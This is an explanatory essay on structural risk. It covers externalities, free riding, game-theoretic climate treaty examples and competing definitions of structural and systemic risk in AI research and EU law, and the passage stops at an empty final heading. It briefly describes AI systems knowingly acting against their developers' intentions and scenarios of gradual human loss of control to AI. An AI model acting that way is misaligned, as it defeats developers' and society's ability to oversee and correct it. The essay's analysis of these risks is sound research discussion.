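# Structural risk in the social sciences, and what climate policy can teach about advanced AI

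## Harm that no single actor intends: the basic ideas

Structural risk is the chance of harm that comes from the incentives and environment facing many actors, and that would fall only slightly if one of them acted differently. Climate change is the usual example. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently applied the term to their field, but the reasoning behind it is older and comes from economics and political science.

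Coal shows how such harm comes about. For some two centuries people burned it to heat homes, drive engines, make steel and generate electricity, and it worked as intended. Few buyers or sellers wished anyone ill, and for most of that time hardly any of them knew that the carbon dioxide from burning coal would trap heat. Households that filled their stoves and power companies that picked the cheapest fuel were making sensible decisions. Together with similar decisions about oil and gas, these choices warmed the planet. By 2024 human-caused warming had reached about 1.36°C above pre-industrial levels, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025).

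Ignorance explains only the early part of this history, because governments have known about the danger for decades and coal use is still growing. Business Today's *Global fossil CO₂ emissions to fall in 2026* (2026) gives a projection of 15.81 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal in 2026, up 0.57% on the year before. That is roughly two-fifths of the 38.2 billion tonnes projected for all fossil sources in *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The ideas below address why people keep doing together what almost none of them would choose as a group.

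### Structure and agency

Social scientists distinguish structure from agency. Structure is the situation in which people act: the prices, rules, rivals and rewards that make some choices easy and others ruinous. Agency is what one actor chooses to do. A mill owner in 1850 who gave up coal out of conscience would have exercised agency. But his competitors would have kept burning coal, sold cheaper cloth and taken his customers, and the atmosphere would have been much the same.

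In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe turned this distinction into a question about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Someone who investigates a crime or an accident usually looks for one person, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Someone doing a structural analysis suspects that no such person exists, because the danger would have been about as great whatever any one person did. They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than what set the snow moving.

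Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent account, the interlocking timetables of the European railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive moves and uncertainty into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied this idea to AI, where analysts had mostly sorted dangers into misuse and accidents. They asked how AI might change the pressures on decision-makers, and how existing pressures might lead people to build or use AI carelessly. Later writers have defined "structural risk" differently.

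How structural a risk is depends partly on the size of the actor. One household that stops burning coal makes no measurable difference. If China or the United States stopped, global emissions would fall noticeably, though the harm would continue. But a government is made up of people with their own incentives, so even a very large actor may not be free to choose as an individual would.

### Costs and benefits that fall on other people

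An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the person who decides to take it. The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea its classic treatment in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), where coal smoke was one of his examples. Smoke from factory chimneys damaged buildings and vegetables, dirtied laundry, and darkened towns so much that people paid for extra artificial light. The factory owners paid for none of this. An owner who prevented the smoke would have borne the whole expense and received only a small part of the benefit, so owners spent too little on prevention.

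Externalities can also be good. Pigou mentioned the lamp at a private front door, which also lights the street for passers-by, and scientific research, which often benefits people who never paid for it. In all these cases, a deal between a buyer and a seller affects someone else. Changing their contract does not help, because that person is not a party to it. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that do uncompensated harm and subsidise those that do unpaid good.

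A public good is a benefit that one person's use does not diminish and that no one can keep others from enjoying, which makes it impractical to charge for. A lighthouse is an example, because every passing ship can see its light and no ship's use of it leaves less for the others. A stable climate is a public good for the whole world.

A common-pool resource is also hard to fence off, but whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Examples include fish in the open sea and the pasture that the American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. The pasture is open to all, and each herdsman tries to keep as many cattle on it as he can. This may work for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease limit the numbers of people and animals. Once those checks weaken, each herdsman's incentive to add cattle leads to ruin, because the owner of an extra cow keeps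 all the proceeds from it while every herd loses some of the grass. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later answered Hardin with cases of communities that managed shared resources well.

The climate fits both descriptions. Its stability is a public good. The atmosphere's room for more carbon dioxide is a common-pool resource, because under any given limit on warming, each tonne one country emits leaves less for the others. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports an estimate that people can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming passes 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

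### Why a shared interest is not enough

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups of self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless somebody compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping. He thought this was true even when they agree completely about what that interest is and how to secure it.

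The obstacle is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. A worker who pays no union dues, for example, still receives the higher wage that the union wins. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the reasoning from one person's point of view. One more contribution will not make the difference if others have given too little to supply the good, and it is not needed if they have given enough, so the person has no reason to contribute in either case.

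One objection is that a sensible person would contribute anyway, fearing that others would follow a bad example and the effort would collapse. Olson answered that in a large group no one notices a single missing contribution, so no one changes plans because of it. His best evidence was that every major state in modern history has relied on taxes rather than voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order.

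Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these arguments precise. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Driving on the right is an example, because nobody benefits from switching to the left when everyone else drives on the right. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the players, however.

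In a prisoners' dilemma, the equilibrium is bad for every player. The name comes from a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if both had kept silent. Olson found the same pattern among competing firms. As long as the price exceeds the cost of making another unit, each firm gains by producing more. When they all do so, the price falls, and depending on demand, every firm can end up with a smaller profit. A firm that foresaw this and held back would earn even less, because it would have less to sell at the same low price.

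A group's failure to cooperate harms its own members, but it doesn't necessarily harm anyone else. When firms fail to cooperate to keep prices high, for example, their customers benefit. Olson noted that a tariff can be a public good for the industry that backs it and a burden on the people who buy its products. With climate change, the group is nearly everyone, so few people are outside it to benefit when cooperation fails.

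In a coordination game, unlike a prisoners' dilemma, each player wants to cooperate if enough others do. Oil tanker design is an example. While few coastal countries require a cleaner standard, the old design is more profitable. Once many of them admit only tankers built to that standard, a shipowner who ignores it loses access to their ports, so adopting it becomes the profitable choice. Both situations are Nash equilibria, and the difficulty is getting from the first to the second.

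### Ten countries and one unit of emissions

A small example shows how the dilemma works. Its figures come from a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), which groups of ten students played for real money. The example leaves out the threat of catastrophe that Barrett and Dannenberg added to the game.

Suppose that ten identical countries can each cut one unit of emissions. Each cut costs the country that makes it 0.10 and slows climate change a little, which is worth 0.05 to each of the ten countries, including the one that made it. A country that considers only itself does not cut, because it would gain 0.05 at a cost of 0.10. For the ten countries together, the same cut is worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, five times its cost.

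A country does better by not cutting, whatever the other countries do. If *k* of the other nine cut, a country that does not cut receives 0.05*k*. If it cuts as well, it receives 0.05(*k* + 1) − 0.10, which is 0.05 less. So no country cuts, and each ends with 0. If all ten had cut, each would have ended with 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Promises alone do not remove the problem, since a country that breaks its promise while the other nine keep theirs ends with 0.45 instead of 0.40.

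This result occurs when a cut costs more than it is worth to the country that makes it, but less than it is worth to all the countries together. If the first condition fails for a country, the dilemma goes away for that country. Suppose one of the ten is large and gains 0.14 from each cut, while the other nine gain 0.04 each. The total is still 0.50. The large country now cuts on its own, because 0.14 is more than the cost of 0.10, and the small ones benefit without cutting, so the group gets one cut out of a possible ten. Olson expected this pattern in small groups. He thought some voluntary effort was likely, but that it would stop well short of what would be best for the group and fall unfairly on the biggest members.

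### What a penalty changes

A world government could fine every country that failed to cut its emissions. A fine of 0.06 would exceed the 0.05 that a country saves by not cutting, so each country would cut regardless of what the others did. National governments fine polluters within their borders in this way. No government has that authority over countries, so any penalty has to come from other countries.

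Suppose each country that cuts emissions also imposes a penalty of 0.02 on each country that does not, perhaps through a tariff, and that imposing it costs nothing. The table shows the result for one country, depending on how many of the other nine cut.

| Other countries that cut | It cuts | It does not cut, no penalty | It does not cut, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
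| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Without the penalty, a country does better by holding back in every row. The penalty makes cutting the better choice once three or more others cut, and it grows heavier for those still outside as each country joins. The prisoners' dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which nobody cuts and one in which everybody does. In the good equilibrium, where everybody cuts, no country faces a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a real case. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile for each country so long as it could count on the others to join.

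The penalty removes the dilemma only if it is large enough. If each country imposed a penalty of 0.005 instead of 0.02, even nine acting together would take only 0.045 from the one that held back. That is less than the 0.05 it saves, so the dilemma would remain.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) examines agreements that link trade to the supply of a public good. Countries that face tariffs under such an agreement may retaliate with their own, and Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that any promise not to do so would be credible. They show that, with retaliation, the linked game is at best a coordination game, and players may well settle on the worse of its two equilibria. In the ten-country example, if each country outside the agreement imposes the same 0.02 penalty on each country inside, the first few to cut face penalties from nearly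 everyone. A country then gains by joining only when at least six others have joined, up from three without retaliation. A country that expects five others to cut will therefore not cut, although all ten would prefer that everybody did.

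## How researchers and policymakers define structural risk

Most writers on structural risk agree that climate change is an example, but they define the term differently. Some use it to mean a way of looking at any danger, and others a separate class of dangers. Regulators use a similar term, "systemic risk", to mean something else. The choice of definition matters in practice because it affects who ought to act. A company that traces a danger to careless engineering will train its engineers better, while a government that traces the same danger to competition will look for a rule that binds every competitor.

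### Before the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that people who study misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain, the person who did harm or the system that failed. Their remedies therefore address only that step: ethical guidelines, limits on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. Often the chain is much longer, with more places to intervene.

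Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a March 2018 crash in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. But according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

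Even with better vision software, the brake would still have been off. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore looked to legislatures, agencies and courts, which can set safety rules and legal liability for a whole industry. If every company must leave the brake on, none loses ground to its rivals by doing so.

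At Uber, existing incentives shaped how people built AI, but AI can also change incentives. A country deters nuclear attack by keeping weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. If AI helped a rival track its submarines and missile launchers, the country's leaders might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if they wanted only to defend themselves. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely without malfunctioning, and perhaps without being used in the fighting. Railway timetables similarly changed what a cautious government could safely do in 1914. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the nuclear scenario, along with monopoly, job losses and the erosion of privacy, as examples of harms that analysts miss if they look only for culprits and malfunctions. They did not claim to know how plausible the nuclear scenario was.

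Autonomous weapons show both influences. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew such weapons could fail dangerously. He expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. An adversary can reason the same way. AI makes speed valuable in war, and the competition for speed pushes governments to accept AI they don't fully trust.

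### A perspective or a category

The title of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article lists accidents, misuse and structure side by side, which makes structure look like a third kind of risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argued that structure is primarily a perspective that an analyst can apply to any risk. They had seen people use the term for several different ideas, and had been confused about its boundaries themselves.

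Some researchers define structural causes as incentives that make people more likely to do harm, even people who are competent and mean well. Such incentives can contribute to accidents, as they did at Uber, and to misuse. For instance, AI researchers may gain a reputation by publishing a powerful language model, which someone else may then use to produce misinformation on a large scale. That person acts deliberately, but the rewards for publishing helped make the misuse possible.

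If Clarke and Whittlestone are right, the question of what share of AI risk is structural has no good answer. Suppose a company's road tests have a 10% chance of killing someone this year. Without commercial pressure the chance would be 2%, because the engineers would leave the brake on. With more careful engineers it would be 3%, because most of them would resist the pressure. Pressure then accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points and carelessness for 7. These add up to 15, more than the total risk, because many of the possible deaths require both causes and are therefore counted twice.

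The company can still compare the two remedies by asking which costs less and which reduces the 10% more. Clarke and Whittlestone recommend asking similar questions about how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, and how far a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

They still accepted that a writer may call a risk structural when structural causes are especially important to it, as long as the writer says so and accepts that the category has vague boundaries. They also found two groups of risks worth naming: AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, and risks that don't look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Both groups partly overlap with accidents and misuse. In one scenario that Clarke and Whittlestone describe, leaders hand more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically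 or militarily. Humanity gradually loses control of its future, although everyone involved is competent and means no harm.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, turned these two groups into three classes according to what comes first. In some cases, a social condition comes first. For example, programmers' strong tradition of publishing their work openly could lead a developer to release a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone can remove. In other cases, the technology comes first. Kilian argues that the software that selects posts on social media is partly responsible for political polarisation. He bases much of this claim on what people widely believe, and researchers still dispute how large the effect is.

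The remaining class is feedback loops, in which society and technology keep changing each other. Kilian describes one between the United States and China. China removed barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own, and the rivalry grew.

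In a loop, however, the choice of starting point is fairly arbitrary, so the third class makes it harder to tell the other two apart. Kilian calls the classification something of a chicken-and-egg problem and concedes that structural risk may be clearer when framed as a perspective. His definition is also very wide, covering the dynamics that arise when people develop and use advanced AI within society, including incentives, chains of events and unequal power. It is hard to think of an AI risk that falls outside this definition, and Kilian accepts that most AI risks have structural underpinnings.

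His more useful addition may be to name trust, power and incentives as three forces behind such risks. Clarke and Whittlestone wrote only about incentives. But a government's incentives depend partly on what it believes about its rivals. If it distrusts them, it may put untested AI into its defences because it expects them to do the same. An inspection scheme that restored some trust could reduce the danger, even if the weapons remained just as useful.

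### Who is to blame

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger attacked the division into accidents and misuse more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He thought that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, was structural, like climate change.

Krueger argued that the terms "accident" and "misuse" are both misleading. Calling a disaster an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, which excuses people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted it to happen, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expected disaster to come instead from ordinary selfishness, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little more danger to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He considered this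 the default for any technology with large externalities, unless governments regulate it.

Several researchers objected in the comments. John Wentworth said he associated "accident" with an obvious danger that nobody had dealt with, which he thought was how most industrial accidents happen. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI company Google DeepMind, thought "structural" was the word that excused people. He pointed out that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners were accidents and people blame Boeing for them, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like one in which no person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but replied that talk of accidents has its own drawback, because it leads people to think that developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

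Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, wanted to keep some word for cases in which an AI system does what its makers never wanted. In his experience, newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have intended an AI catastrophe, even after repeated explanations. But he agreed that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover every case. If two countries at war each used AI as they intended and together killed everyone, he would call that neither an accident nor misuse.

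Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word, as Byrnes suspected. The rest is easier to settle if we separate blame from the power to prevent harm. In the example of ten countries and one unit of emissions, a country that refuses to cut adds to everyone's losses, and the others may fairly blame it, but it could not have prevented the damage by itself. A risk can therefore be structural even when many of the people who contribute to it are at fault.

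### Would one change have prevented the harm?

Google DeepMind's safety researchers have proposed a more exact test. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental tasks. Dafoe is one of the co-authors. They describe four areas of risk:

- misuse, in which a user deliberately does harm with an AI system;
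- misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions;
- mistakes, in which the system does harm without knowing it;
- structural risks, which arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems.

A harm belongs in the last area if no single change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. Like Clarke and Whittlestone, they add that the areas overlap and do not form a categorisation.

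Climate change is clearly a structural risk by this test. No single driver, oil executive or power-station engineer could have prevented it by acting differently, and a filter on any one chimney would not have prevented it either.

Whether climate change counts as structural depends, however, on the word "prevented" in Google DeepMind's definition. A very large emitter that stopped burning coal would reduce climate change but not prevent it, so climate change is structural under this definition whichever emitter one considers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had earlier used a slightly different standard, which was whether the risk would stay about the same if one actor changed its behavior. By that standard, climate change is structural only with respect to smaller emitters.

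The difference matters more in an industry with a few leading companies. Suppose four companies develop a dangerous technology, and their chances of causing a disaster this year are independent. The most reckless has a 15% chance and the other three have 1% each. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.85 × 0.99³, or about 17.5%. If the reckless company became as careful as the others, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. One company accounts for most of the danger, so a regulator could greatly reduce it by dealing with that company alone.

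Now suppose the reckless company closes and one of the other three takes over its customers and its habits. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.99², or about 16.7%, which is almost the same as before. The mill owner who gave up coal was in the same position. To judge whether a risk is structural, one therefore has to know how a large company's rivals would respond, as well as its share of the market. They might fill the gap, as in this example, or they might copy a careful leader, in which case one company could reduce the danger by more than its own share.

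Another difficulty with Google DeepMind's test is that it can give one answer for a single event and another for the continuing risk of similar events. An engineer would have prevented the Uber crash by leaving the brake enabled, so by this test the crash was not structural. But as long as companies gain by taking such chances, someone is likely to take them, and other crashes will follow.

The definition also depends on which single changes count. Shah and colleagues mention a person's behaviour and an AI system's alignment and controls, but not a new law. Leaving out laws seems right, although they do not explain why. If one law counted as one change, almost no risk would be structural, because a world government could deal with even climate change by passing a single tax. The test makes sense only if it is limited to changes by those who are subject to the incentives and excludes changes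 to the incentives themselves.

Later in the same work, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes operate for so long that people have, in principle, plenty of time to respond. Climate change fits this description too. The outbreak of war in 1914 fits it less well, because governments had only days to decide once mobilisation began. A market crash that automated trading programs cause within minutes may be impossible to prevent by changing any one program, yet it leaves people no time to respond. So the two descriptions cover somewhat different cases.

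Shah and colleagues mostly describe harms that develop slowly. AI companions may draw people away from real relationships. AI systems may take over political and economic responsibilities one by one, until people have little control left. If everyone consults the same AI assistant on moral questions, society's values may stop developing. The researchers leave all of these risks outside their plans, because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can hardly create. They note only that better alignment methods would make it easier to carry out whatever solutions society chose.

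### Systemic risk in finance and risk analysis

People easily confuse structural risk with systemic risk, an older term from the study of banking. When one bank fails, others that lent it money may fail too, until credit dries up across the economy. In 2003 George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott defined systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than only its individual parts. In their view, the evidence for this risk is that most or all of the parts move together.

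The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, extended the idea beyond banks in the same year. Its *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* dealt with natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism. Under its definition, a risk was systemic if it affected systems on which society depends, such as health care, transport and telecommunications. This is very different from structural risk, because a terrorist attack can have systemic effects even though a single group planned every step.

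The International Risk Governance Center (IRGC) in Lausanne emphasises how failures spread. Its *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) define a systemic risk as the threat that individual failures, accidents or disruptions pose to a system through contagion. Drawing on the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, the guidelines list several typical features: the parts of the system depend closely on one another, small causes can have large effects, chance plays a big role in the outcome, and the damage can cross borders and spread from one field to another.

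Renn also helps to explain why people neglect such risks. People usually learn by trial and error, but in a system with a tipping point, an error may bring benefits for years before it causes harm, and that harm may be too severe for anyone to learn from. The IRGC adds two reasons that would apply equally well to structural risk. Everyone is responsible for some part of the system but nobody has the authority to act on the whole, and each actor gains in the short run by free riding.

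Systemic and structural risk overlap, and the IRGC counts climate change as a systemic risk. The 2008 financial crisis was arguably both systemic and structural. When the Queen asked why nobody had seen it coming, the British Academy replied that everyone had seemed to be doing their own job properly, and often well. The individual risks looked small, and nobody had added them up to see the vast risk to the whole system.

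Some risks are systemic but not structural in the way that climate change is. The Aral Sea in Central Asia, once one of the world's four largest lakes, began to shrink in the 1960s after irrigation projects diverted its two main rivers. By 2007 it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size. Its bed became a salt desert, and poisonous dust from it damaged people's health across the region. The IRGC treats this as a systemic risk because the damage spread from one system to another and the lake could not recover. It was not structural in the same way as climate change because Soviet planners had ordered the irrigation, and a single government could have decided otherwise.

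Pigou's coal smoke, by contrast, was a structural problem but not a systemic one, because no system broke down and no failure spread from one factory to the next.

Forecasters of armed conflict use "structural risk" differently, to mean the slow-changing conditions, such as poverty, weak government or a recent civil war, that make violence more likely in one country than in another. They contrast these conditions with triggers such as a disputed election. The conditions resemble the slope in the avalanche comparison, but they need not work through anyone's incentives.

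### What "systemic risk" means in European law

The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a legal meaning that differs from all of these. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* web page, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' wide reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

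In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Carey (2025) explains how the meaning of "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act differs from its meaning in finance. Economists who study banking crises examine failures that start inside the financial system and spread through its connections. The AI Act also covers harm that arises from a model's interaction with society, such as damage to democratic processes. Banking crises are well documented, whereas many of the AI harms that legislators had in mind were still speculative. Legislators added the category late, after the release of ChatGPT had made their original proposal outdated. In Carey's view, they used it largely as a stand-in for their own uncertainty and left AI companies to decide much of what it means.

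The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives some support to this criticism. Groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake helped draft the code, which companies may follow to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs it must identify the systemic risks "stemming from the model", analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. The company writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every company must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation.

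In this procedure, each company assesses its own model. This suits dangers that come from what a model can do, such as helping to design a biological weapon. It is less well suited to the pressure that led Uber's engineers to switch off a brake, because that pressure did not come from anything the car could do. When they assess their models, signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must also gather outside information on each risk and take account of serious incidents with similar models. For the outside information, the code suggests studying competitors' models and forecasting trends in the field.

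Even so, the Act may reduce structural risk without naming it. Its duties apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a less careful rival will undercut it there.

The table compares the main definitions.

| Source | What the term covers | Test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Technology and incentives that shape each other | Would the risk stay about the same if one actor changed? | How rivals would respond to the change |
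| Clarke and Whittlestone | Incentives that lead even competent, well-meaning people towards harm | How much would new incentives reduce the risk, compared with other measures? | A firm boundary between structural and other risks |
| Kilian | Interactions between AI and society, including trust and power | None; he sorts risks by what came first | A way to say that a risk is not structural |
| Shah and colleagues | Harm from several people, organisations or AI systems interacting | Would changing one person or one AI system have prevented it? | Changes that reduce a harm without preventing it |
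| IRGC (systemic risk) | Failures that spread through a connected system | Can trouble in one part threaten the whole? | Harm that builds up without contagion |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models | Does the risk come from those capabilities, and can it spread at scale? | Competitive pressure among developers |

### Is the term too broad to be useful?

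Krueger applies "structural" to most existential risk from AI, and Clarke and Whittlestone hold that one can take a structural perspective on any risk. A label this broad gives little help in choosing among risks, so a foundation that decided to fund work on "structural risk" would still not know which projects to support.

Clarke came to share some of these doubts. In a comment below the post with Whittlestone, Clarke wrote that the concept now seemed mostly to add a confusing layer of abstraction. Clarke thought the main point was simply that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often all three. One could call a risk structural if it was mostly due to incentives, but Clarke thought it was unclear what "mostly" meant and saw little need for the label.

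Clarke was answering a reader who had a different complaint, about Clarke and Whittlestone's statement that the Uber crash could also be described as an accident involving some incompetence. The reader found it hard to believe that the engineers did not know they were making the car less safe, and thought it more likely that they had put appearances before safety, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. Clarke largely agreed. The reader also hoped that others would adopt the distinction between AI risks with structural causes and other risks that AI makes worse.

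Another commenter in the exchange recommended a scale from the law, which runs from intended harm, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have expected. This describes the state of mind of Uber's engineers better than "accident" or "misuse" does. It also shows how the harm from burning coal went from something hardly anyone could have foreseen in 1850 to a known side effect today. But the scale grades only what people knew. It doesn't show whether someone else in their place would have done the same, which a regulator needs to know before deciding whether to punish one company or change the rules for all of them.

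The best defence of the term is that different causes call for different remedies. A commenter on Krueger's post used guns as an example. Better safety procedures can prevent an actor from firing a real gun instead of a prop, and better laws and security can prevent school shootings. For deaths in war, which have structural causes, the commenter suggested better international relations. Krueger accepted that such distinctions might help in a few settings but thought guns were a poor comparison for AI.

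The example also shows where the criticism of vagueness is fair, because "better international relations" doesn't specify an incentive or who could change it. Pigou's analysis of coal smoke was just as structural, but he could say who gained from the smoke, who was harmed by it, and how a government could tax the difference between private and social costs.

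## Economic theory of externalities and treaties

Since Pigou, economists have studied how far private decisions depart from the common interest and how to align the two. A government can tax or limit a harmful activity within its borders, or decide who has the right to do what. No one can impose such remedies on sovereign countries, so economists who work on treaties study which agreements countries would keep voluntarily.

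### Too much risk, and a tax to correct it

Suppose a chemical plant has a 10% chance of exploding this year. An explosion would cost the owner $10 million and the neighbours $90 million. The owner can take safety measures that each lower the chance by one percentage point. The cheapest costs $50,000, and each further measure costs $200,000 more than the one before.

Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to the owner, which is 1% of $10 million. The owner takes the first measure and stops, leaving a 9% chance of an explosion. But each point is also worth $900,000 to the neighbours, which makes it worth $1 million in total. The first five measures are therefore worth taking, because the fifth costs $850,000 and the sixth would cost $1,050,000. The owner has left the risk at 9% when 5% would be best for everyone together, without misjudging their own interests.

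A Pigouvian tax charges the owner for the harm to others, which here is $900,000 for each percentage point of remaining risk. With the tax, each measure saves the owner $1 million, so the owner adopts five of them. Some risk remains because removing it would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

The general rule is to add precaution until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to everyone. If *B*(*q*) is the total benefit of *q* units and *C*(*q*) is their cost, the best amount *q*\* satisfies *B*′(*q*\*) = *C*′(*q*\*), where the prime marks denote the benefit or cost of one more unit. The right tax equals the part of *B*′(*q*\*) that goes to other people, which is all of it when a factory's smoke harms only its neighbours.

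A court could give the owner the same incentive by awarding the neighbours $90 million after an explosion, provided the owner could pay. If the company is worth $40 million, it cannot lose more than that, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth at most $400,000 to it. It would then take two safety measures and leave the chance of an explosion at 8%.

Pigou called the investor's own return the private net product and the return to everyone the social net product. He found gaps between the two in farming as well as in factory smoke. Tenant farmers nearing the end of a lease often took so much out of the soil that yields fell for years afterwards. Pigou also saw that remedies could create bad incentives. Irish courts setting fair rents tended to look at a farm's current output. In one case he cites, two brothers had divided a farm equally, and the good farmer won a rent cut of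 7.5% while the bad one won 17.5%.

### Bargaining instead of a tax

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1960) thought that other economists turned to taxes and prohibitions too readily. Preventing harm to a factory's neighbours harms the factory, so the task is to avoid the more serious harm. He argued that if the two sides can bargain freely, they will reach that outcome themselves.

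In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy crops worth $3. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3 after other costs, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

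Bargaining can lead to solutions that a simple compensation rule would miss. Suppose the farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and the cattle destroy $3 of it. With full compensation, the farmer still earns $2 and has no reason to stop planting. But the rancher would pay anything under $3 for the field to lie empty, and the farmer would accept anything over $2.

Later economists named this argument the Coase theorem. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase did not mean to offer a theorem and did not regard costless bargaining as his central insight. He used it as a convenient fiction to expose the Pigouvian tradition, which he saw as equally fictional. As Coase stressed, people actually have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it, which often costs more than the bargain is worth.

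Bargaining is much harder when many people are involved. Suppose that smoke from a factory does $3 of harm to each of 100,000 townspeople, and that a filter costs $50,000. The filter is worth buying, but each resident has reason to free ride on the others' payments. Giving the residents a right to clean air does not solve the problem if the factory needs everyone's consent, because any one of them can hold out for a large share of its profits. Coase accepted that government regulation might well do better here. He added that officials make mistakes and face political pressure, and that doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest course.

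Bargaining also requires clear rights. The farmer and the rancher know before they start whether the rancher is liable, but countries have never settled how much each may emit. A country that offers to pay others to burn less coal in effect concedes that they are entitled to burn it.

Payments between countries can themselves invite free riding. The economist Scott Barrett, whose experiments with Dannenberg supplied the figures for the ten-country example, considered payments to countries that conserve their rainforests in a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. A payment by any one rich country would benefit many countries that had paid nothing.

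People not yet born cannot bargain. They will bear much of the harm from today's emissions, but they cannot sue present emitters or pay them to stop. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, describes this as free riding across time, in which the present generation enjoys the benefits of high emissions and leaves the damage to later ones. A government may choose to protect future people, but that protection depends on its goodwill.

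### A price or a limit

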